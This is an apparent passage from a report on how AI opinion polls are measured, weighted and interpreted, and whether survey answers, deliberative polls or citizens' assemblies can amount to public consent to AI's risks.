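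A habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer suggests could matter even more for the question of accepting risk. Ipsos asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity by 2050, and how likely it was to create such abundance that people could live off it. In India, 71% called the destruction of humanity at least somewhat likely, the highest share in the 21 countries, and 81% said the same of abundance, so at least 52% said both. Since 69% of Indians were more excited than concerned about AI, at least 40% felt that way while also thinking it at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity.

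It is more plausible that many of these people tend to answer "likely" to anything than that they accept the enormous risk their answers literally imply. But this habit can't explain every favourable answer from a poorer country. In Nigeria, 81% also thought abundance was likely, while only 43% thought destruction was, so Nigerians distinguished between the two statements.

### Testing whether a scale works alike

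Researchers have a statistical test for some of these problems, called measurement invariance. It assumes that a person's rating of a statement depends on an underlying attitude:

rating = τ + λ × attitude

The number λ is how much the rating rises as the attitude becomes more favourable, and τ is the rating that someone with an attitude of zero would give. Researchers estimate both in each country from how answers to several related questions go together. Configural invariance means the same questions belong together everywhere. Metric invariance means λ is also the same, which allows researchers to compare relationships, such as whether people who see more benefits are more supportive. Scalar invariance means τ is the same as well, which researchers need before they can safely compare averages.

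Suppose people in two countries have the same average attitude of 1, and λ is 0.8 in both. If τ is 4.0 in the first country and 4.5 in the second, where people give high ratings more freely, the average ratings are 4.8 and 5.3. A pollster who compared these ratings would report a half-point difference in opinion that does not exist.

Jungherr and colleagues ran the test on six questions about military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Treated as one scale, the six questions had metric but not scalar invariance, so ranking the nine countries by average support would be unreliable. Scalar invariance held when they separated lethal from non-lethal uses. They therefore used the single scale to study what correlates with support for military AI, and compared countries on lethal and non-lethal uses separately. These results cover only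 military AI, so they do not show whether ratings of AI's general benefits and risks are comparable across countries.

*Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, repeated its analysis using only questions that enough people had answered in every country. The results hardly changed (their correlation with the originals was 0.994). The paper still warns that such checks "do not establish language invariance". If a mistranslated word affects most of the questions, dropping some of them will not reveal it.

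Research on political attitudes suggests how large the problem could be. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) reports that widely used scales have repeatedly failed tests of scalar invariance, which check whether average scores can be compared across groups. Different survey programmes placed the same national population up to 0.7 standard deviations apart. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a gap that large could put half the population above a given point in one programme and three-quarters above it in another. When a programme repeated its own questions, consecutive results differed by only 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations. Changes within one series, such as Australia's answers to the Lowy Institute, are therefore safer to interpret than gaps between countries.

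Researchers disagree about whether a scale must pass the test before they use it to compare countries. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) reanalysed trust in scientists in 68 countries and regions and found that some rankings changed with the scoring method. If a scale fails the test, small gaps between countries are doubtful, but a very large gap can still be meaningful. Most AI polls can't be tested, because the test needs several related questions and polls typically ask only one that weighs benefits against risks.

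### What a "global" average counts

The last step is to combine the countries. Take three invented countries where people say whether AI does more good than harm:

| Country | Population | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 million | 70% |
| B | 15 million | 40% |
| C | 5 million | 25% |

Counting each country equally gives (70 + 40 + 25) / 3 = 45%. Counting each person equally gives 0.80 × 70 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 25 = 63%. The median, the middle country's figure, is 40%. A newspaper could accurately report either that most people like AI or that fewer than half do in the average country.

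In the "total" that Ipsos published for Google, 53% of people lean towards excitement about AI. This total weights the 21 countries equally, so Ireland counts as much as India. Weighting them by population raises the figure to about 61%, mostly because India has nearly half of the people in the 21 countries. The weighted figure is no more accurate, because about 1,000 Indians with internet access would represent 1.4 billion people, many of whom had never heard of AI.

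The 21 countries in the survey hold well under half of the world's population and do not include China, Indonesia or Pakistan. Google nevertheless presents the results as what people think "globally", for example that 58% consider fostering AI innovation in science and medicine more important than protecting industries through regulation.

Pew reports the median across countries, so one unusual country has little effect on the result. But the medians for different answers can come from different countries, so they may not add up to 100%. The three medians for 2025, for example, total 92%.

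Press reports can also introduce errors. Gault wrote that a median of 43% of people across Gallup's 37 countries used AI daily, but Cave reported that a median of 57% had never tried it. The 43% is therefore almost certainly the share who had ever used it. Even in the United States, only 23% use it daily.

### Surveys in China

Many international surveys, including Pew's 2025 survey, Public First's survey of 15 countries and the one Ipsos ran for Google, leave China out. Chinese rules require foreign organisations to work through licensed local firms, and officials must approve social surveys in advance. Gallup did survey China, where 93% answered favourably.

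People may be careful about what they tell a stranger in a country that punishes dissent. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg measured this with list experiments in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019). One group of respondents sees a list of harmless statements, and another sees the same list with a sensitive one added. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their answer to the sensitive one. If the groups agree with 1.5 and 2.1 statements on average, about 60% must agree with the sensitive statement. In Robinson and Tannenberg's online survey, support for the Chinese government was about 25 percentage points lower by this method than when they asked directly.

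Even if Gallup's 93% for China were inflated by 25 points, 68% would still be favourable, about the same as in Israel (69%) and far above the 36% of Americans who saw AI as mostly helpful. The true error is probably smaller, since doubting a chatbot is less dangerous than criticising the government. But the Chinese government promotes AI as a national goal, so criticism of AI could seem political to some respondents.

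Government influence can also contribute to sincere optimism. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that media use in China was associated with seeing more benefits in AI but not more risks, perhaps because the government controls how the media portray it. Other studies it cites found that people who trust their government more tend to view AI more favourably. So the Chinese results are good evidence that people there expect AI to be useful, but weaker evidence of what they would think if they heard more criticism of it.

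### Sixty Chinese and fifty-two Germans

Brauner and colleagues also compared Germany and China in their own survey. As in their larger survey of 1,100 Germans, each person rated 15 of 71 statements about AI's future. Germans were more cautious than Chinese participants. But the researchers recruited people through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student sent the survey to friends, colleagues and family. After removing unsuitable responses, they had 60 people from China and 52 from Germany, with median ages of 28 and 25. Almost nine in ten of the Chinese participants had a university degree.

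The larger survey shows the errors such a sample can produce. The first three rows of the table are averages on a scale from −100% to +100%. The last row is the weight people gave to risk relative to benefit, the b in Fox-Glassman and Weber's formula.

| Measure | 60 Chinese | 52 Germans | 1,100 Germans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 3.5% | 18.4% | 34.7% |
| Perceived benefit | 21.5% | 7.1% | −5.2% |
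| Overall value | 19.7% | −11.9% | −19.7% |
| Weight of risk relative to benefit | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Perceived risk differs by 16 points between the two German samples and by 15 points between the small German and Chinese samples. In the small samples, Chinese participants gave risk about twice as much weight as Germans did, but using the larger German sample removes about half of that gap. The difference in overall value between the two countries is more convincing, because it is four times as large as the difference between the two German samples and larger surveys found a difference in the same direction.

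The ratings of single statements are the least reliable. Each participant rated only 15 statements, so on average about 11 Germans and 12 Chinese people rated each one. One German moving from one end of the scale to the other would shift a statement's average by 18 points. Brauner and colleagues advise caution about individual statements but assume that the overall differences would also appear in more diverse samples. That is likely for overall value but uncertain for risk, since a broader Chinese sample might differ from these 60 people as much as the 1,100 Germans differ from the 52.

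## Whether survey answers can count as a population's consent

Consent usually requires more than a favourable answer, even in a survey whose sample matches the population, whose question states the risk and the benefit in numbers, and whose translations are exact. If 60% of people in such a survey said they would accept the risk of AI, a government or an AI company might claim that the public had agreed to it. But a patient who consents to surgery has thought about it, can refuse, and puts only her own life at risk. People who answer a poll about AI probably don't meet any of these conditions. Dreksler and colleagues say that one use of opinion research on AI is to give the public a voice, but they warn that surveys have limits as a form of participation.

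### Do people have a view to report?

In the late 1950s, American researchers put the same policy questions to the same people up to three times, about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed the answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, and 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing coins. Converse suggested that the public consists mainly of people who never change their minds and people who answer at random. If a share s never changes, then

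s + (1 − s) / 2 = 13/20

and s is 30%. By this reckoning, seven in ten people had no real opinion on the typical question.

Converse also tested whether people were answering at random or gradually changing their minds. If they were changing their minds gradually, their answers in the third interview should resemble those in the second more than those in the first. But the answers from both earlier interviews predicted those in the third equally well. This pattern was clearest for the most abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power.

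In *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974), Pierce and Rose used the same interviews but rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans held true attitudes. They argued that people's answers can vary over time even when they hold true attitudes. Other researchers blamed the questions, because someone with a steady attitude may struggle to place it on a vaguely worded scale.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued instead, in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, that most people hold several conflicting ideas about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind first. Recent news and earlier questions in the same survey make some ideas easier to recall. In a Cold War experiment they describe, 37% of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. People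 in both groups presumably valued fairness and distrusted communists, and the earlier question brought fairness to mind.

This account fits opinions about AI well, since the same person can easily think of a useful chatbot, a threatened job and a film about killer robots. It also means that a person can honestly give opposite answers in March and June without having learned anything in between. In interviews with the same Americans six months apart in 1980, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer to typical questions both times, compared with the roughly 30% expected by chance.

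The best reply to the objection that many people answer surveys at random is that their answers largely cancel out in a large sample, so the overall result can still be meaningful. The Lowy Institute's repeated question gives a rough test. The share of Australians who said AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026. If 70% of respondents had chosen between the two answers at random, they would have added 35 points to the total both times. The other 30% would have had to supply 17 points in 2024 and 29 in 2026, so the share of them who saw greater risks would have jumped from 57% to 97%. That is hard to believe, so the share answering at random must have been far below 70%.

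A steady trend does not prove that people have settled views, however. If news about AI grows more alarming, more people think of the same worry when a pollster calls, and the average shifts in one direction. Opinion also does not move the same way everywhere. Concern has grown in Australia, Sweden and several other countries, but Stanford HAI reports that in Ipsos's yearly international survey, the average share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products has risen.

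Zaller later acknowledged that his 1992 theory overlooked some attitudes that are less conventional and harder for political leaders to shape. Fear of extinction from AI could be one of them, although nobody appears to have tested this by asking the same people several times. Patients are often unsure about surgery too, and doctors still accept their signed consent. But a doctor can explain the operation and ask again on the morning it takes place, while a pollster usually asks once, without warning.

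### Low priority and wide use

People may also have a view but give it little thought. In the poll that Jain reported for The Argument, an American magazine, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, roughly a third of the voters who named AI. Voters who prioritised AI were hardly more likely than others to expect extinction, so most of them probably had jobs, children or electricity bills in mind.

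When people give an issue low priority, their survey answers are a less reliable guide to what they would tolerate later. Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that Americans opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but not how strongly voters would react when it happened in 2022. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will matter to voters only after a crisis. If so, people who accept a risk of catastrophe today might withdraw their acceptance after the first serious accident, which they could not do if it caused extinction.

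But giving AI a low priority does not amount to accepting its risks. Few people would name dam safety among their top two issues, but that doesn't mean they consent to unsafe dams. The result also depends on the question, since just over a third of people in Public First's 15-country survey counted AI among their top concerns.

The widespread use of AI may not show that people accept its dangers, though it would by the reasoning of Chauncey Starr, who inferred acceptable risk from what society tolerated. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland answered a questionnaire that researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, had sent to 7,000 random addresses. Some 87% had used at least one AI tool in the past year, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful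 or uncontrollable. At least half of the respondents must therefore have used AI while being that worried about it.

People can consistently use AI and support a ban on advanced AI. Someone who stops using a chatbot loses its benefits but barely reduces the danger, because they are one customer among hundreds of millions. Even a person who would vote for a ban therefore has little reason to give up existing AI. Some people also use AI because their employer requires it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by living under it. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

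People's use of AI is better evidence that they accept smaller risks to themselves, such as wrong answers or lost privacy, because they can avoid much of that risk by not using it. In the Swiss survey, 62% were satisfied with the tools and 5% were dissatisfied, but 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI's development strictly.

### Who chooses the question

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made a more radical criticism in a 1972 lecture titled "Public opinion does not exist". He argued that pollsters tacitly assume that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He thought the third assumption was the most misleading, because pollsters ask about problems that interest the politicians and organisations who pay them, so respondents may be answering questions they have never asked themselves.

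In the survey Ipsos ran for Google, 58% put innovation in science and medicine ahead of protecting industries through regulation. The question set a popular goal against an unattractive reason for regulation. In polls for the Safe AI Campaign and the Future of Life Institute, 69% of Australians favoured strict rules when pressed to take a side, and 64% of Americans wanted a pause until AI is proven safe. A politician could use Google's poll to argue for light rules and the campaigners' polls to argue for strict ones.

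Sponsors seem to influence which questions get asked more than they distort the answers. In early 2026, about a third of Australians said AI's benefits outweigh its risks in both the Safe AI Campaign's poll and a poll by the Lowy Institute, which doesn't campaign on AI. Gallup partnered with Microsoft on the survey of 37 countries, and Americans were still among the most pessimistic people in it. In the Politico poll, 61% of the Americans who took a side chose a pause, close to the campaigners' 64%.

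Some projects take money from groups with different interests. *Democracy and AI* (2025), a report by the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit that collects public views on AI from many countries, lists the Future of Life Institute and Google's charitable arm among the organisation's funders, and OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners. Companies, governments and civil society groups can submit questions for its surveys. This mix makes it less likely that one interest will decide all the questions, though people without an organisation still cannot submit their own.

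Bourdieu's objection also applies to questions about acceptable risk. When ordinary people have set the agenda themselves, they have not chosen to discuss how large a chance of catastrophe to accept. After the Swiss survey, EPFL gathered 40 residents for four days in November 2025 and let them pick the issues. They chose the role of the state, access and education, work, labelling of human and AI-made content, and responsible practices. They also asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions on its own, but they treated this as a matter of control, not of how much danger to accept.

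Pollsters should still ask about rare disasters, because the public can't have a say in them otherwise. Few people would think to ask what chance of failure is acceptable in an aircraft engine, yet regulators must settle on one. Having many sponsors ask the question in different ways is better than leaving it out, and so is asking people to name their own worries before giving them a list.

### Majorities and the people they outvote

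A patient can consent to a risky operation because the life at stake is her own. Neither she nor a group of patients can consent for someone else. If 60% of a population accepts a chance of catastrophe from AI, they consent only for themselves, and the other 40% face a danger they refused. The argument applies to any share below 100%. In Australia, the University of Queensland's SARA survey found the public about evenly split over a 1% risk, so either accepting or rejecting it would go against the wishes of many people.

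The reply is that governments routinely settle shared risks by majority, since nobody can give each citizen a separate level of air pollution or chance of war. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted against, and the station never opened. Nearly half the voters lost the benefits they wanted, and the country accepted the result. Requiring everyone's consent would give each citizen a veto over roads and vaccines as well as AI.

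A rule of unanimous consent would also have to apply to pausing AI development. People who would have been cured by a more advanced AI did not agree to a pause either, and Bostrom would say that delay imposes a risk on them too. If each side needs the other's permission, the rule forbids both development and a pause.

But a poll lacks several of the features that make majority rule fair to the losing side. Before the Zwentendorf vote, Austrians argued for months, and everyone knew that the result would count. Anyone could vote, while a poll reaches perhaps a thousand people, who don't expect to decide anything. Voters who lose can also try again, and a later majority can close a power station. If a majority accepted a risk of extinction and the extinction happened, nobody could reverse the decision. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for changes that are hard to undo.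 Anyone who accepts that reasoning would want a larger majority for accepting the risk of an AI catastrophe than for building a reactor, though no obvious principle determines how much larger.

An answer against the risk may deserve more weight than one in favour. A patient can validly refuse an operation without understanding every detail, but a doctor who relies on a patient's consent must make sure the patient understood. If the same applies to polls, a majority that refuses a 1% risk gives a government a good reason not to impose it, even if many respondents thought about it only briefly. A majority that accepts the risk gives permission only if respondents knew what they were accepting. Supporters of faster development could reply that refusing the risk also harms people, and that millions should not go without treatment because of a vague fear.

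### Risks that cross borders

Austria also shows why one country's decision may not be enough. Austrians had voted against nuclear power in their own country, but in 2000 the Czech Republic started a nuclear power station at Temelín, near the Austrian border, despite Austrian protests. Austrians therefore still live with some of the risk of nuclear power.

An AI catastrophe could spread much further than a reactor accident. Even if every American accepted a chance of human extinction, the other 96% of the world's population would bear that risk too, as would people not yet born. International law partly recognises this kind of problem. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a country planning a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border to notify the countries at risk and let their public comment, but it doesn't require their agreement.

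No country held a world vote before burning coal or building nuclear weapons. A government might cite these precedents, along with its duty to its own citizens, in its defense. But the precedents show only that governments have imposed global risks, and many people in low-lying countries would dispute that they had a right to.

Treating a worldwide survey as consent requires deciding how much each person's answer should count. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, starts from the principle that every person in the world counts equally. He calls this defensible but not the only choice, since an AI survey might reasonably give more weight to countries that develop AI or have more influence over its regulation. Counting people equally would give India and China together about 35% of the weight. In many of the surveys, both are more hopeful about AI than most rich countries,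 so a world majority could accept a risk that Americans, Australians and the British refuse. Weighting by AI capability would give most of the weight to the United States and China.

Researchers also know some populations' views better than others'. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) cites research criticising AI studies for focusing on Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic populations, while the use of surveys to capture people's values is growing quickly.

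### Asking people after they have discussed it

Some researchers accept that quick answers are weak evidence and try to improve them by giving people information and time. The best-known method is the deliberative poll, developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin. Researchers survey a sample of people, send them balanced briefing material, and have them discuss it in small groups and question experts. They then repeat the survey. A control group answers both surveys without the briefing or discussions, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

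In October 2023, Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University ran a deliberative poll for Meta, the owner of Facebook, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report that 1,545 people spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. The table shows the share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact.

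| Country | Participants | Share of invited people who took part | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 32% | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 402 | 40% | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 44% | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 393 | 41% | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Views became more favourable in all four countries, by between 4 and 9 points. Participants became less likely to agree that students will lose the ability to think critically, but more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data. Some may have changed their minds through experience instead of discussion, since the share who had used a chatbot rose by between 7 and 12 points over the same period.

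Chang and colleagues' claim that the results generalise to each country's population is doubtful. YouGov drew the participants from its opt-in panels, and fewer than one in ten of the people it first interviewed ended up taking part. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, although a Pew survey a few months later found that only 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Two-thirds of the German participants had the school certificate that qualifies people for university. Weighting by age, sex and education cannot fully correct for participants' interest in AI.

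Control groups make a deliberative poll's results easier to trust. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues ran an experiment with a control group, according to the *Science and Technology* research page of Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses Fishkin's laboratory. Participants learned about particular ways of using AI in decision-making and became more supportive of it overall.

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and three other companies to gather 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports, without giving percentages, that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. A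 poll that offered only "accept" or "refuse" would have missed these conditions. People often attach conditions to their consent, as when a patient agrees to an operation only if a particular surgeon performs it.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also held a deliberation on AI laws in October 2025, described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. At the deliberation, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that help make decisions about people in areas such as hiring and housing. A simple random sample of 52 people would have a margin of error of almost 14 percentage points, so the Colorado results can show only large differences.

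### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is smaller and usually lasts longer than a deliberative poll, and its members write recommendations together. In Belgium, 60 people met over three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI in Europe. They watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, questioned experts, and chose their own themes. The panel's report, published by the citizen participation organisation Missions Publiques, gives the members' average agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8. Worry about AI's development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5.

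These are very large shifts for three weekends, and it is hard to know what caused them. There was no control group, and members who had spent months on a project with friendly organisers may have wanted to sound positive at the end. Missions Publiques itself says the figures apply only to the panel. The organisers invited 16,200 people at random, of whom 1,170 (7.2%) enrolled, and then chose a mix of ages, regions and backgrounds, deliberately including many people under 25.

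The Swiss assembly shows the effect of volunteering more clearly. Of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. These volunteers were better educated than other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers corrected part of this imbalance when they picked the final 40, as the table shows.

| Group | Degree-level education | Right-leaning (8–10 on a 10-point scale) |
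|---|---|---|
| All 734 respondents | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| 177 volunteers | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| 40 members | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Selection can match a group to the population on education, but everyone in the final 40 was still willing to talk about AI for two weekends. The assembly recommended a federal AI office, long-term research funding, support for people changing careers, and labels for work made by humans. Its members also said they did not want AI used in every area of life. They summed up their view as "good servant, bad master", which endorses AI on the condition that people stay in control of it.

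### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project tries to do something similar for the whole world. For each round of its Global Dialogues, it recruits about 1,000 people from 50 to 70 countries through the online panel Prolific. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes on a platform that combines questions with written discussion, according to the project's *Global Dialogues*. In 2025, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, and 28% thought an AI system should overrule existing laws or officials when it calculates that this would give a better result. The first result was similar in three rounds between March and August, according to the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*.

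If the 58% figure is right, it weakens the argument that governments can accept AI's risks on the public's behalf, since many people don't think their representatives decide well. But the figure may reflect people's views of politicians more than their views of AI.

The organisation calls the project the world's most representative system for understanding what the public expects of advanced AI. Hadfield, who works there, put a number on how representative it is. His index compares each group's share of the sample, p, with its share of the world's population, q:

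index = 1 − ½ × Σ|p − q|

Suppose the world had two countries, with 80% and 20% of its people, and a sample took half its members from each. Each country's share of the sample would differ from its share of the population by 0.3. Half the sum of these differences is 0.3, so the index is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. To match the population, 30% of the sample would have to be replaced with people from the larger country.

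Hadfield scored how well surveys represent the world's population by country, sex and age. The Global Dialogues averaged 0.34 over seven rounds, which he classes as poor. Even a perfectly planned sample of 1,000 would score only 0.79, because it could not cover all 2,699 groups. The World Values Survey has averaged 57,600 people per round but scored about 0.20 because it included fewer countries. By this measure, the Global Dialogues do better than a much larger and more expensive survey, but they are still far from representative of the world's population.

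Hadfield also calculated how much information remains after weighting. In the two-country example, a sample of 1,000 would be equivalent to only about 735 people, because each person from the larger country would have to count more than once. For the Global Dialogues, which had an average of 1,075 participants, weighting by country, sex and age would leave the equivalent of about 350. Leaving out participants who match none of the groups in the population data reduces this to 189. A random sample of 189 has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the 58% still looks like a majority. Weighting by country and by whether people live in towns or the countryside leaves the equivalent of only about 96 participants. The margin is then 10 points, and the majority is no longer certain. Like most online surveys, the Global Dialogues mainly lack rural people.

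### What discussion can and can't add

In Meta's forum, the Belgian panel and Arnesen's experiment, people became more favourable to AI after discussing chatbots or watching demonstrations of medical software. At the Harvard event on the danger AI poses to humanity, the audience heard about extinction and raised its estimate of that danger. The opinions people form after learning about AI depend on what they are taught, so whoever chooses the topic, speakers and briefing material has some power over the result. Meta chose the countries and the subject for its forum, though an advisory committee checked the briefing for balance.

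A deeper limit of deliberation is that the participants have thought about the issue but millions of other citizens have not. Fishkin's defence is that the results show what the public would think if everyone had the same chance to learn. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to similar arguments about imaginary social contracts, pointing out that a hypothetical agreement does not bind people as an actual one does. By that reasoning, an assembly can advise a government on what people might come to accept, but it can't consent for them.

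One way around this, which Ireland has tried, is to let a citizens' assembly advise and the whole population decide. In 2018, after an assembly recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, two-thirds of voters agreed. In 2024, voters rejected an amendment on the family by about two to one and another on care by about three to one. Both amendments also came from an assembly's recommendations, though the government had changed some of the wording. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
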